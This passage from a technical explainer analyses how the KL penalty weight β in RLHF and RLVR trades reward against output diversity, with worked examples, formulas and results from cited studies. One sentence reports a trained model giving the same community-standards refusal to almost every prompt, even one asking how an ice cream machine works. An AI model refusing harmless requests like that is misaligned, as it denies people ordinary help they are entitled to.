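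Under plain maximisation, any positive reward for mentioning women leads to a policy that always does so. With a KL penalty, a reward can instead produce an even split. Suppose 20% of the reference model's texts mention women. A reward of β log 4 for mentioning women multiplies the weight of those texts by four, from 0.2 to 0.8. The other texts also have a weight of 0.8, so women are mentioned in half of the target distribution. The difficulty is finding the right size of reward, which distributional control calculates from the stated requirement.

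RLHF with a KL penalty can target nearly the same distributions as distribution matching, because the reward β log(p/π₀) makes any distribution p the target, provided that p gives no probability to outputs that the reference never produces. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general. The added generality is in how developers can specify the target and which divergence they can minimise.

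### Reference as prior, reward as evidence

The formula for the target has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the target as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood of the evidence that the reward provides.

exp(r/β) can be treated as a probability if rewards are never positive. When rewards have an upper limit, subtracting a constant from all of them meets this condition and leaves the target unchanged. In the example, subtracting 1 gives values of exp((r − 1)/0.5) equal to 0.14 for A, 0.67 for B, 0.82 for C and 1 for D. If a judge accepts each output with that probability, a sample from the reference is accepted 44% of the time. The probability that an accepted sample is A is 0.50 × 0.135/0.442 = 0.153, which equals A's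 share of the target.

In these terms, J/β is a lower bound on the log probability that a reference sample passes, and the gap between the two is the KL divergence from the policy to the target. Maximising such a bound is called variational inference, and statisticians use it to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute.

How literally we can take the Bayesian reading depends on the reward. If r is the logarithm of a real probability, such as the chance that readers find a text inoffensive, and β is 1, then the target is the reference model conditioned on being inoffensive. With β = 0.5, that probability is squared, as if two independent judges both had to accept the text. Most reward models produce scores with no such meaning, so the Bayesian reading doesn't determine the correct β. Korbak and colleagues concede that it gives little guidance on such settings. It also doesn't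 explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL to the reference.

### Choosing the target, then approximating it

Korbak and colleagues see the main practical benefit as separating modelling from inference. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, for example by exponentiating a reward or applying a strict rule. Such a rule might give zero probability to any reply with a curse word and leave the relative probabilities of all other replies unchanged.

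Inference means producing samples that follow the target, and training is only one way to do this. The simplest alternative is rejection sampling, which draws outputs from the reference model, discards unacceptable ones and tries again. With a checker that accepts only correct answers, this gives the filtered model. For the exponential target, we can use the judge above and keep each output with the probability given there. The kept outputs then follow the target exactly, without any training. In the example, each kept output takes between two and three draws on average. If only one sample in a million passed, each would take about a million draws, and training would become worthwhile.

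This division helps locate the cause of a collapse. Suppose a policy trained on the example with β = 0.5 ended up with 90% of its probability on D. The target gives D only 11%, so the training caused the collapse. If the target itself gave D 90%, a better training algorithm would still produce a narrow policy, and the developer would have to change the reward, the reference or β to fix it.

However, Korbak and colleagues go too far in calling the choice of target independent of how it will be approximated. A target far from the reference is harder to reach with either method, because the samples that matter most are rare at the start. A developer may reasonably prefer a slightly worse target that training can reach.

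### Does divergence minimisation explain the success?

Korbak and colleagues also argue that the penalised method works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their argument is a double dissociation, which separates two causes by removing each in turn. Reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL penalty, and they cite examples from translation to code generation. Distributional control, which minimises the forward KL without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to the penalised method's. They conclude that "reinforcement learning" is only one way to describe the penalised method, and not an illuminating one.

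No experiment on the penalised method could decide between the two descriptions, because the derivation shows that both give the same objective and therefore the same gradients. The argument has to rest on comparing distributional control with plain reward maximisation. Distributional control differs in two ways at once, since it minimises a divergence and its target is broad. Minimising a divergence does not preserve diversity if the target is narrow; a policy that exactly matches a target with all its probability on D has collapsed completely. The comparison therefore supports only the more limited conclusion that a broad target anchored to the reference preserves diversity, whichever algorithm is used.

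The result also depends on the reward. If every output has the same reward, the target is the reference distribution, so matching it perfectly leaves the model unchanged, including any tendency to produce worthless outputs.

The claim that reinforcement learning fails without the penalty also needs qualifying, because training without it need not break down within an ordinary run. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. RLHF Book shows a run in which GRPO trained OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with β = 0. Over about a million sampled replies, the reward kept climbing while the KL to the reference rose and then wandered, and the lecture describes the curves as healthy. But the curves track reward and KL, and neither would reveal a loss of diversity like the one in Wang and colleagues' planning experiment.

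## How do the penalty weight and temperature trade diversity against score?

The target gives each output its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z. Z cancels when we compare two outputs, and taking logarithms gives a formula that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to predict when a target will be narrow:

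$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

At β = 0.5, the log ratio of D's probability to C's is the sum of a reference term, log(0.05/0.15) = −1.10, and a reward term, 0.1/0.5 = 0.20. The sum is −0.90, so C is still about 2.5 times as likely as D.

When β is small, even a tiny difference in reward outweighs the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two outputs that are equally likely under the reference but differ in reward by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-reward output is more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely under the target. It is therefore almost certain to be chosen over the other, even though in the usual RLHF set-up a reward difference of 0.1 means that people are predicted to prefer it only about 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.05, the same difference gives odds of about 7 to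 1.

The target distribution depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the target unchanged, so β values from different papers are hard to compare unless the rewards have the same scale.

### The four outputs at different penalty weights

The table shows the four-output example again, from no reward training in the top row to almost no penalty in the bottom row. The last column leaves out the worthless output A and rescales the other three.

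| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL to reference | Effective outputs | Effective outputs without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.43 | 0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.299 | 0.399 | 0.221 | 0.081 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.455 | 0.278 | 0.113 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.433 | 0.357 | 0.196 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
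| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.278 | 0.378 | 0.343 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | <0.0001 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 0.96 | 1.75 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As β decreases, the average reward keeps rising, but diversity rises at first and then collapses. The effective number of outputs peaks at about 3.6 near β = 0.8. Much of the initial fall from that peak is harmless, because it comes from A disappearing. The spread among the three good outputs keeps getting more even until β reaches about 0.11, so down to that point a smaller penalty improves both the score and the variety of good outputs. Below it, the score improves at the expense of variety. Going from β = 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.09 to the average reward, while the effective number of outputs falls from about three to about one.

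Lowering β slightly from a very large value increases the target's entropy if the better-scoring outputs tend to be rarer under the reference, and decreases it if they tend to be more common. Entropy rises at first in this example because the most common output has the lowest reward. If A and D swapped rewards, entropy would fall from the start.

Setting the log-ratio to zero gives the value of β at which two outputs are equally likely. For C and D it is 0.1/log 3 = 0.091, and for B and D it is 0.2/log 6 = 0.112. No single β makes all three equal. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this formula on a toy policy with two good regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1.0 but a lower reference probability. The formula put the switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy did change its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. (Two outputs with equal rewards never switch, whatever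 the value of β.)

### Choosing β when a checker gives the reward

With rewards of 0 and 1, the whole trade-off depends on one property of the reference model, the probability a that it answers the prompt correctly. Dymetman derives the target's success rate μ from it. In terms of odds, the penalised objective multiplies the reference's odds of success by exp(1/β):

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\frac{a}{1-a}\,e^{1/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\beta}=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

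The KL to the reference also has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mu\log\frac{\mu}{a}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-a}.$$

As μ approaches 1, this approaches log(1/a), the KL of the filtered model.

| Reference success rate | β for a 90% target | KL at 90% | KL of the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The same β therefore has very different effects on different prompts. A β of 0.23 raises a success rate of 10% to 90% and a rate of 50% to about 99%, but raises a rate of 1% to only 45%. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate and calculating β from it, since "90% correct" means the same thing for every model. This calculation requires a, the reference model's success rate, which developers can estimate by running the checker on a batch of the model's samples.

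RLVR experiments often use much smaller values of β. At β = 0.001, the target multiplies the odds of success by exp(1000), so even a prompt that the reference solves once in a billion attempts has a target success rate indistinguishable from 100%. The same is true at β = 0.0001, so both settings have practically the same target, the filtered model, and any difference between their results must come from how training proceeds.

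### The most reward for a given KL

Any policy with a higher average reward than the target must also have a larger KL to the reference. Otherwise its penalty would be no larger than the target's and its J would be higher, which is impossible because the target maximises J. For example, the policy that always produces B has a KL of 1.20 and a reward of 0.80, while the target at β = 0.1 has a lower KL of 0.99 and a higher reward of 0.91.

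The targets for different values of β form a frontier of average reward against KL, and β is the frontier's slope at each target. At β = 0.1, one more nat of KL can add at most 0.1 to the average reward.

We can also trace the frontier by minimising the KL subject to a required average reward. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proves that the solution has the same exponential form. From this it concludes that RLHF often loses diversity because a policy can satisfy the objective by concentrating on a few high-reward replies while staying close to the reference. This doesn't follow, because the objective has a unique optimum and so doesn't allow a free choice between a broad policy and a narrow one. Narrowing also moves the policy away from the reference, since a policy that only produces replies from a set with total probability s under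 the reference has a KL of at least log(1/s).

For long texts, though, that minimum is small per token. If a model produces only outputs that together hold one millionth of the reference's probability, the minimum KL is 13.8 nats, which is less than 0.03 nats per token in a 500-token reply. A model can therefore lose much of its variety while its KL per token stays low.

Near the reference, the frontier has a simple shape. A slight tilt towards reward increases the average reward in proportion to 1/β and the KL in proportion to 1/β². If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference, this gives

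$$\text{gain in average reward}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

In the example, σ is 0.43. At β = 1, the formula predicts a gain of 0.18, and the actual gain is 0.17. At β = 0.1, it predicts 0.60, but the actual gain is 0.48 because the reward cannot go above 1. If rewards under the reference were normally distributed, the formula would be exact for every β.

This may explain the square-root pattern that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 from their RLHF experiments on dialogue assistants, and that the Bayesian reading left unexplained. However, the pattern is weak evidence that their training followed the frontier, because along almost any smooth path away from the reference, reward at first changes in proportion to the distance moved and KL in proportion to its square. A worse path therefore has the same shape with a smaller constant.

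*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) traces such curves by training with different values of β on three datasets. Its method, DAR, reaches higher rewards at lower KL than the other online RLHF methods. The curves measure slightly different things, though, because DAR penalises distance from both the current policy and the initial model, and the comparison uses a blend of the two for DAR. The result therefore doesn't show that the other methods fall short of the frontier, as it would if all the methods used the same measure of KL.

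### Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature T is a setting for generating text from a finished model. It divides each token's logit by T before the softmax, so values below 1 favour the likeliest tokens and values above 1 flatten the distribution. β is also a temperature in a mathematical sense, because it divides the reward in the exponent, but the two have different effects. If we could apply T to whole outputs, the target would become proportional to

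$$\pi_0(x)^{1/T}\,e^{r(x)/(\beta T)}.$$

A temperature of T scales the reward term as a penalty weight of βT would, but it also flattens the reference. Raising β moves the policy back towards the reference, while raising T moves it towards a uniform distribution, which for language is nearly all gibberish.

In the table, the β = 0.05 target gives D 66% of the probability. Setting T = 2 changes the probabilities of B, C and D to 0.17, 0.32 and 0.51. The effective number of outputs rises from 2.3 to 2.7, and the average reward falls from 0.96 to 0.93. Temperature recovers less diversity after a more complete collapse. With the β = 0.01 target, D still has 84% of the probability at T = 5, and the effective number is only 1.7.

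In this version, T also never changes the order of outputs by probability. If training has made a good answer rarer than a bad one, it stays rarer at any temperature. Real models apply T to one token at a time, which only approximates the formula. A single unlikely token early in a reply can also spoil the rest.

A trained policy may stay accurate at higher temperatures than its base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model's accuracy dropped above T = 1 as its text became less coherent, while the accuracy of the version trained by reinforcement learning stayed relatively stable. On one set of competition problems, raising T from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, about the same as the base model's at T = 0.6. But equal entropy doesn't mean the two models produce the same range of answers.

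Taking more samples at the same temperature can recover little diversity. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with several valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a checker that identifies which solution a model found. They took eight samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on each of 128 graph problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. On programming problems with several hundred valid outputs each, about 500 samples contained between one and four of them.

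d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a higher temperature brought out more solutions, sometimes with a loss of accuracy. Combining answers from two different models also covered more solutions than either model alone, because each had settled on different ones. These tests don't include GPT-5.6 Sol as it was before reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much of its concentration came from that training.

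### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling leaves the reference model unchanged. It draws n replies, scores them all and keeps the highest. How far this moves the output distribution depends only on n. Give every possible reply a rank u between 0 and 1, from worst to best, so that ordinary samples spread evenly over the range. The best of n samples then has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

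$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n when rewards vary continuously without ties, and at most that otherwise. The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000, but each answer takes n times as much computation.

In the four-output example, best-of-4 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.06, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.19. The average reward is 0.83 and the KL is 0.57, below the limit of 0.64. A target distribution with the same KL would score about 0.84, so best-of-4 is very close to the frontier. Best-of-n can still collapse when n is large. For example, best-of-100 returns D 99% of the time.

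Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. If D scored 100 instead of 1.0, the best-of-4 probabilities would stay the same, but the target at any β in the table would put nearly all its probability on D.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared best-of-16 with RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Both methods started from the same supervised model, trained on example summaries, and used the same kind of reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 beat RLHF on summaries, though RLHF did better on following instructions. Across single summaries of many different posts, the best-of-16 summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's, or more so, while the RLHF summaries were slightly less varied. Selecting by reward therefore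 doesn't by itself explain that loss of variety.

### Early stopping, adaptive β and no penalty

Early stopping keeps the KL low by ending training before the policy has moved far, but the resulting policy is generally not on the frontier. After three exact gradient steps on the checker version of the example, the policy was correct 87% of the time, B was 12 times as likely as D, and the KL to the reference was 0.33. A target with the same success rate keeps B six times as likely as D, as in the reference, and has a KL of 0.30. The policy's extra KL comes entirely from the added unevenness among the correct answers.

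Adapting β to hold the KL at a chosen level amounts to choosing a point on the frontier. In the example, a KL of 0.99 nats gives β = 0.1. This method doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward would lead the controller to double β. But the chosen KL has to be reachable. Every target in the example has a KL below 3 nats, so a controller set to 3.5 would keep lowering β until only D remained. Developers now seem to prefer a fixed β. RLHF Book notes that the training library TRL removed its adaptive controller in a rewrite and that another codebase, open-instruct, uses a constant 0.05.

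Other recipes set β to zero. A comment on Korbak's forum post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, argues that this can work if developers tune PPO well and training changes the policy only a little. The second condition matters because PPO, the algorithm behind much early RLHF, limits how far the policy moves in each update but not in total. Without a penalty, the reference affects the result only as the starting point, and the outcome depends on when training stops.

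### What happens when researchers vary β

In theory, a larger β always lowers the average reward, and a very large one returns the policy to the reference model's level of diversity. Several experiments contradict one or the other of these predictions.

Kirk and colleagues report the clearest exception for diversity, in which a larger penalty reduced it. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and found that RLHF with β = 0.05 had much lower diversity in wording and meaning than the supervised model, which was also the reference. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. They then trained with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, expecting larger values to restore some diversity, but larger values lowered it and generally made the summaries worse.

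In theory, diversity can fall as β rises. In the four-output example, the effective number of outputs drops from 3.6 at β = 0.8 to 3.1 at the reference, which is less diverse than the targets near it. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, however, the reference was far more diverse than the trained policy, so a strong enough penalty should have brought the policy's diversity back up to that level. The most likely explanation is that training did not reach its target at the higher settings, perhaps because noise in the KL estimate grew with β, though Kirk and colleagues did not identify the cause.

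*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found the opposite, in line with the theory. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity more than raising the sampling temperature during training did. Stronger penalties also preserved more paths in Wang and colleagues' planning task. Kirk and colleagues' result therefore isn't a general rule, but it means developers can't assume, without measuring diversity, that a larger β will protect it.

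The prediction about reward fails most clearly at small β. *SuperHF* (2023) trained RLHF models with ten penalty weights, including zero. The reward was −2.86 with no penalty, peaked at −1.85 with β = 0.2 and was −2.13 at 0.4. The decline from β = 0.2 to 0.4 fits the theory, but the low reward at small β doesn't, because a smaller penalty constrains the policy less and should allow higher reward. The paper attributes the low reward to unstable training. With no penalty, the paper's own alternative to RLHF answered almost every question designed to provoke harmful answers with nearly the same notice about violating community standards. It gave this reply even when asked how an ice cream machine works.

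The best β differs across more recent experiments. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied β in online DPO, which trains on comparisons between the policy's own fresh samples, and found that the smallest value did best. In the part of the data with KL estimates, the rating from a separate "gold" judge, a stand-in for true quality, peaked at 1,122 with β = 0.002 and at 357 with β = 0.1. The KL estimates at those peaks were 0.89 and 0.06, so the stronger penalty had kept the policy very close to its starting point.

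*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead found that the middle of three β values, 0.03, worked best. But it also adjusted the weight of an exploration bonus whenever it changed β, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

In RLVR, the tested penalty weights β are so small that the theory predicts almost no difference between their target distributions. *AGPO* (2026) compared β = 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 using a 7-billion-parameter maths model on five problem sets.

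| Problem set | pass@1, β = 0 | pass@1, β = 0.001 | pass@256, β = 0 | pass@256, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2% | 76.3% | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Olympiad | 38.6% | 37.4% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 28.5% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.2% | 10.0% | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 81.3% |

The penalty lowered single-attempt accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points and did not improve coverage. This result may not carry over to ordinary GRPO, because AGPO learns mainly by lowering the probability of wrong answers, which the paper says makes it less dependent on the penalty. Performance without a penalty also declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that a smaller penalty weight worked better, with β = 0.0001 outperforming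 0.001.

Since the targets are practically identical, these differences probably reflect how much the penalty slows the policy's progress towards them. None of the three 2026 studies measured the variety of correct answers to a single problem in these comparisons, so a developer who used the comparisons to choose β could lose that variety without noticing.

### Entropy and accuracy during training

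Another way to measure the trade-off is to follow a single run over time. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming, with β = 0. They found that accuracy R and the average entropy per token H followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset (this a is not the success rate above). The exponential of the entropy is an effective number, here of possible next tokens, so the law says that accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls. When the entropy reaches zero, the effective number is 1 and accuracy can rise no further than b − a.

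The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. The curve's constants were the same for three training algorithms, which suggests that they depend on the model and the data.

In these runs entropy fell from the start, whereas in the four-output example it first rises. Cui and colleagues' own analysis explains the difference. To a first approximation, one step of natural policy gradient, an idealised version of the usual update, changes the entropy by

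$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\log\pi(x),\,A(x)\bigr),$$

where η is the step size and A(x) is the advantage. Entropy falls when likely outputs also score well, and it rises when rare ones do. At the reference in the example, this covariance is negative because the most likely output is worthless. Language models are usually better calibrated than that on their training problems, so the answers they favour tend to be right. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance, in the version for ordinary policy gradient, stayed positive throughout training.

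The law describes runs with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. It doesn't show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy, because both change as training proceeds, and making fewer errors is enough to lower a model's entropy somewhat. Cui and colleagues point out that the patterns differed in studies with other models or training data. They also improved on the plain runs by applying a KL penalty only to the tokens that contributed most to the covariance.

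*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the supposed trade-off more directly. It used an adaptive entropy bonus to hold a model's entropy near its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose and ended higher than in a run where entropy collapsed. Accuracy can therefore improve without the loss of entropy that Cui and colleagues' law describes. But steady entropy doesn't guarantee that the model has kept a variety of correct solutions.

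## Can the exact optimum of the penalised objective still be narrow?

At β = 0.01, the target in the four-output example puts 99.99% of its probability on D. A policy that matched this target perfectly would have collapsed despite the KL penalty.

Some theorems appear to rule out a narrow optimum. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, study a language model that writes subtly wrong reasoning steps for training an error detector. They prove that if the reference gives every output nonzero probability, so does the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and they conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

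The target gives positive probability to every output the reference can produce, as the theorem requires, because it multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), which is never zero. But at β = 0.01, C turns up about once in 7,300 samples, B about once in 80 million, and A less than once in 10⁴², so in practice sampling would almost never produce more than two of the four outputs.

Positive probability is a poor test for collapse because the softmax gives every token some probability as long as the logits are finite, so even a language model trained with no penalty would pass. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty weight approaches zero.

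The formula for the target does give one stronger guarantee, which is that an output with the highest reward is never less likely under the target than under the reference. This holds because Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference, so it can't exceed the value of exp(r/β) for the highest reward. The guarantee doesn't cover outputs with even slightly lower rewards. For example, B, with a reward of 0.8, falls from 30% to one in 80 million. The guarantee is most useful when many outputs share the highest reward, as they do with a checker.

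### Equal rewards keep the reference's ratios

GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a target is diverse only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. The numbers above show how a small β and unequal rewards can violate it. With equal rewards, β makes no difference, because the reward term in the log-ratio formula is zero:

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_2)}.$$

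In the checker version of the example, the target gives B 44% and D 7% at β = 1, and 60% and 10% at β = 0.2. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the correct answers. B therefore stays six times as likely as D at every β, although both are equally correct.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs, including two equally good regions, one of them rarer under the reference. The policy started from a uniform distribution. After 3,000 training steps it favoured the region more common under the reference, and it never favoured the rarer one. Poor exploration can't explain that result, because the policy started out sampling both regions equally often.

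How narrow such a target is depends entirely on the reference. If the reference makes one correct answer 99 times as likely as another, the effective number of correct answers is 1.06. Ratios of this size arise easily in long texts. Suppose two proofs are each 100 tokens long, and the reference gives the tokens of one a probability of 0.9 each and those of the other 0.8 each. The first proof is then about 130,000 times as likely as the second. (For diversity in meaning, what counts is the total probability of all the ways to write each proof, and those totals may be closer together.)

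When correct answers earn equal reward, the target is no more uneven among them than the reference was, so it is narrow only if the reference strongly favours one of them. The paper's title, which says that KL-regularised reinforcement learning is designed to collapse, therefore overstates this case.

### The limit as β falls to zero

As β falls towards zero, wrong answers disappear from the target while the ratios among correct answers stay fixed. The limit is the filtered model, which gives each correct output x the probability π₀(x)/a and each wrong output zero, where a is the reference's total probability of a correct answer. In the example, the filtered model excludes A and gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the reward model never produces ties, the same limit puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output.

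Dymetman proves that the target approaches the filtered model in several senses, including that the forward KL, KL(filtered model‖target), goes to zero. This divergence equals log(1/μ), where μ is the target's success rate, and in the example it is already below 0.01 at β = 0.2. The reverse KL is infinite at every positive β, because the target still gives wrong answers a little probability and the filtered model gives them none.

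All fully correct policies tie when β is exactly zero, but at a small positive β the filtered model scores higher than any other fixed policy. This is because it has the smallest KL to the reference of all fully correct distributions, as Dymetman shows. In the example, its KL is 0.69, compared with 1.20 for always answering B.

Keeping three answers instead of one therefore raises J by 0.51β. At β = 0.001, that is about 0.0005, equivalent to one-twentieth of a percentage point of accuracy. The broad policy is still the optimum, but the objective does very little to push training towards it.

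### Diversity preserved or bias inherited?

Dymetman presents the fixed ratios as a strength, because the filtered model keeps as much of the reference's structure as full correctness allows. On the web page for their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues describe the same property as a persistent reference bias.

There is a good case for calling it preservation, because filtering divides the probability of every correct answer by a, which makes each one more common in absolute terms. D goes from 5% to 10%, and the chance of seeing it at least once in twenty samples rises from 64% to 88%. For the exact target, pass@k is at least as high as the reference's at every k. If a policy's pass@k on its own training problems falls below the reference's, training did not reach the target.

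The ratios may also contain information the checker lacks. A correct solution may be rare because it is clumsy or reached the right answer by luck.

On the other hand, how often a method appears in training text is weak evidence of whether it will work on a new problem. Lochab and colleagues argue for an even split among correct answers because it is more robust. If one of B, C and D stops working after training, the worst case for the filtered model is losing B. It would then succeed 40% of the time, compared with 67% for an even split.

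This argument depends on the worst case. If each answer is equally likely to fail, a single sample succeeds 67% of the time on average under either policy. But with two samples, the even split succeeds at least once 89% of the time, compared with 85% for the filtered model.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what to split evenly. If a checker reads only the final answer, adding ten tokens of filler to a correct solution leaves it correct, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ versions of that filler. An even split over correct strings would therefore put almost all the probability on padded text. Keeping the reference's ratios prevents this, because the reference rarely produces such padding.

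The most sensible target would probably keep the reference model's probability ratios among wordings of one solution and even out the probabilities of different solutions. But then someone has to specify which strings count as the same solution.

### A model trained to answer 1 or 2

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on a task with no such difficulty. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and give the number in a set format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. They repeated training with a range of penalty weights and random seeds.

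Most runs reached a reward close to 1, but all except one of the unmodified runs collapsed to a single answer. Most of them settled on the answer 1, which the base model already favoured.

The target alone doesn't predict a collapse this complete. If 80% of the base model's valid replies were "1", the same would be true of the target at every β. Always answering "1" would match the target only if the base model almost never answered "2". The runs that settled on "2" don't match the target either, since it gives "1" a higher probability than "2" at every β. The drift towards common outputs and the sampling noise described earlier could each move a policy this far from the target.

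So the experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty doesn't prevent collapse in practice, but it doesn't show that these runs collapsed because they matched their target. Changing the target did help. With the modified reward described next, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format, possibly because the drift depends on the difference between the two probabilities and so vanishes at an even split but not at 80:20.

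### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

The modification, called mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), uses the log-ratio formula in reverse. Instead of asking which target a reward produces, GX-Chen and colleagues ask which reward would make all good outputs equally likely. They set a threshold c for a good output and choose as an anchor z the good output with the highest reference probability. The new reward is

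$$\bar r(x)=\begin{cases} r(x) & \text{if } r(x)<c,\\[4pt] r(z)+\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(x)} & \text{if } r(x)\ge c.\end{cases}$$

A good output that is rare under the reference receives a bonus just large enough to offset its low probability. Every good output then has the same weight in the target, π₀(z)exp(r(z)/β), while bad outputs keep their original weights.

Here is the four-output example with the original rewards, β = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8. B is the anchor.

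| Output | Reference | Reward | New reward | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.101 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.455 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.278 | 0.300 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.70 | 0.113 | 0.300 |

The effective number of outputs rises from 3.5 to 3.7, and the average original reward rises from 0.73 to 0.81. But the KL to the reference more than doubles, from 0.27 to 0.58. An ordinary target with that KL would score about 0.84, roughly 0.03 more than the even split. At β = 0.01 the effect is much larger. The old target nearly always produces D and scores 1.00, while the new one gives B, C and D a third each and scores 0.90.

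This trade makes sense if the differences above the threshold are mostly noise in the reward model. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. If we raise it to 0.85 at β = 0.01, B no longer counts as good, and its share drops from a third to 0.005%. If developers know the range of the reward, they can fix the threshold in advance. Otherwise, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest using an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch.

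In practice the algorithm also picks the anchor from the current batch of samples. It needs only the rewards and the reference probabilities, which training with a KL penalty already computes. It can't directly raise the probability of a good output that the policy never samples.

### Results on chat and molecules

For a task without a checker, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chat logs, and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, another policy gradient method. They sampled ten replies to each test prompt and scored them with a second reward model not used in training.

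| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Kinds of reply in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

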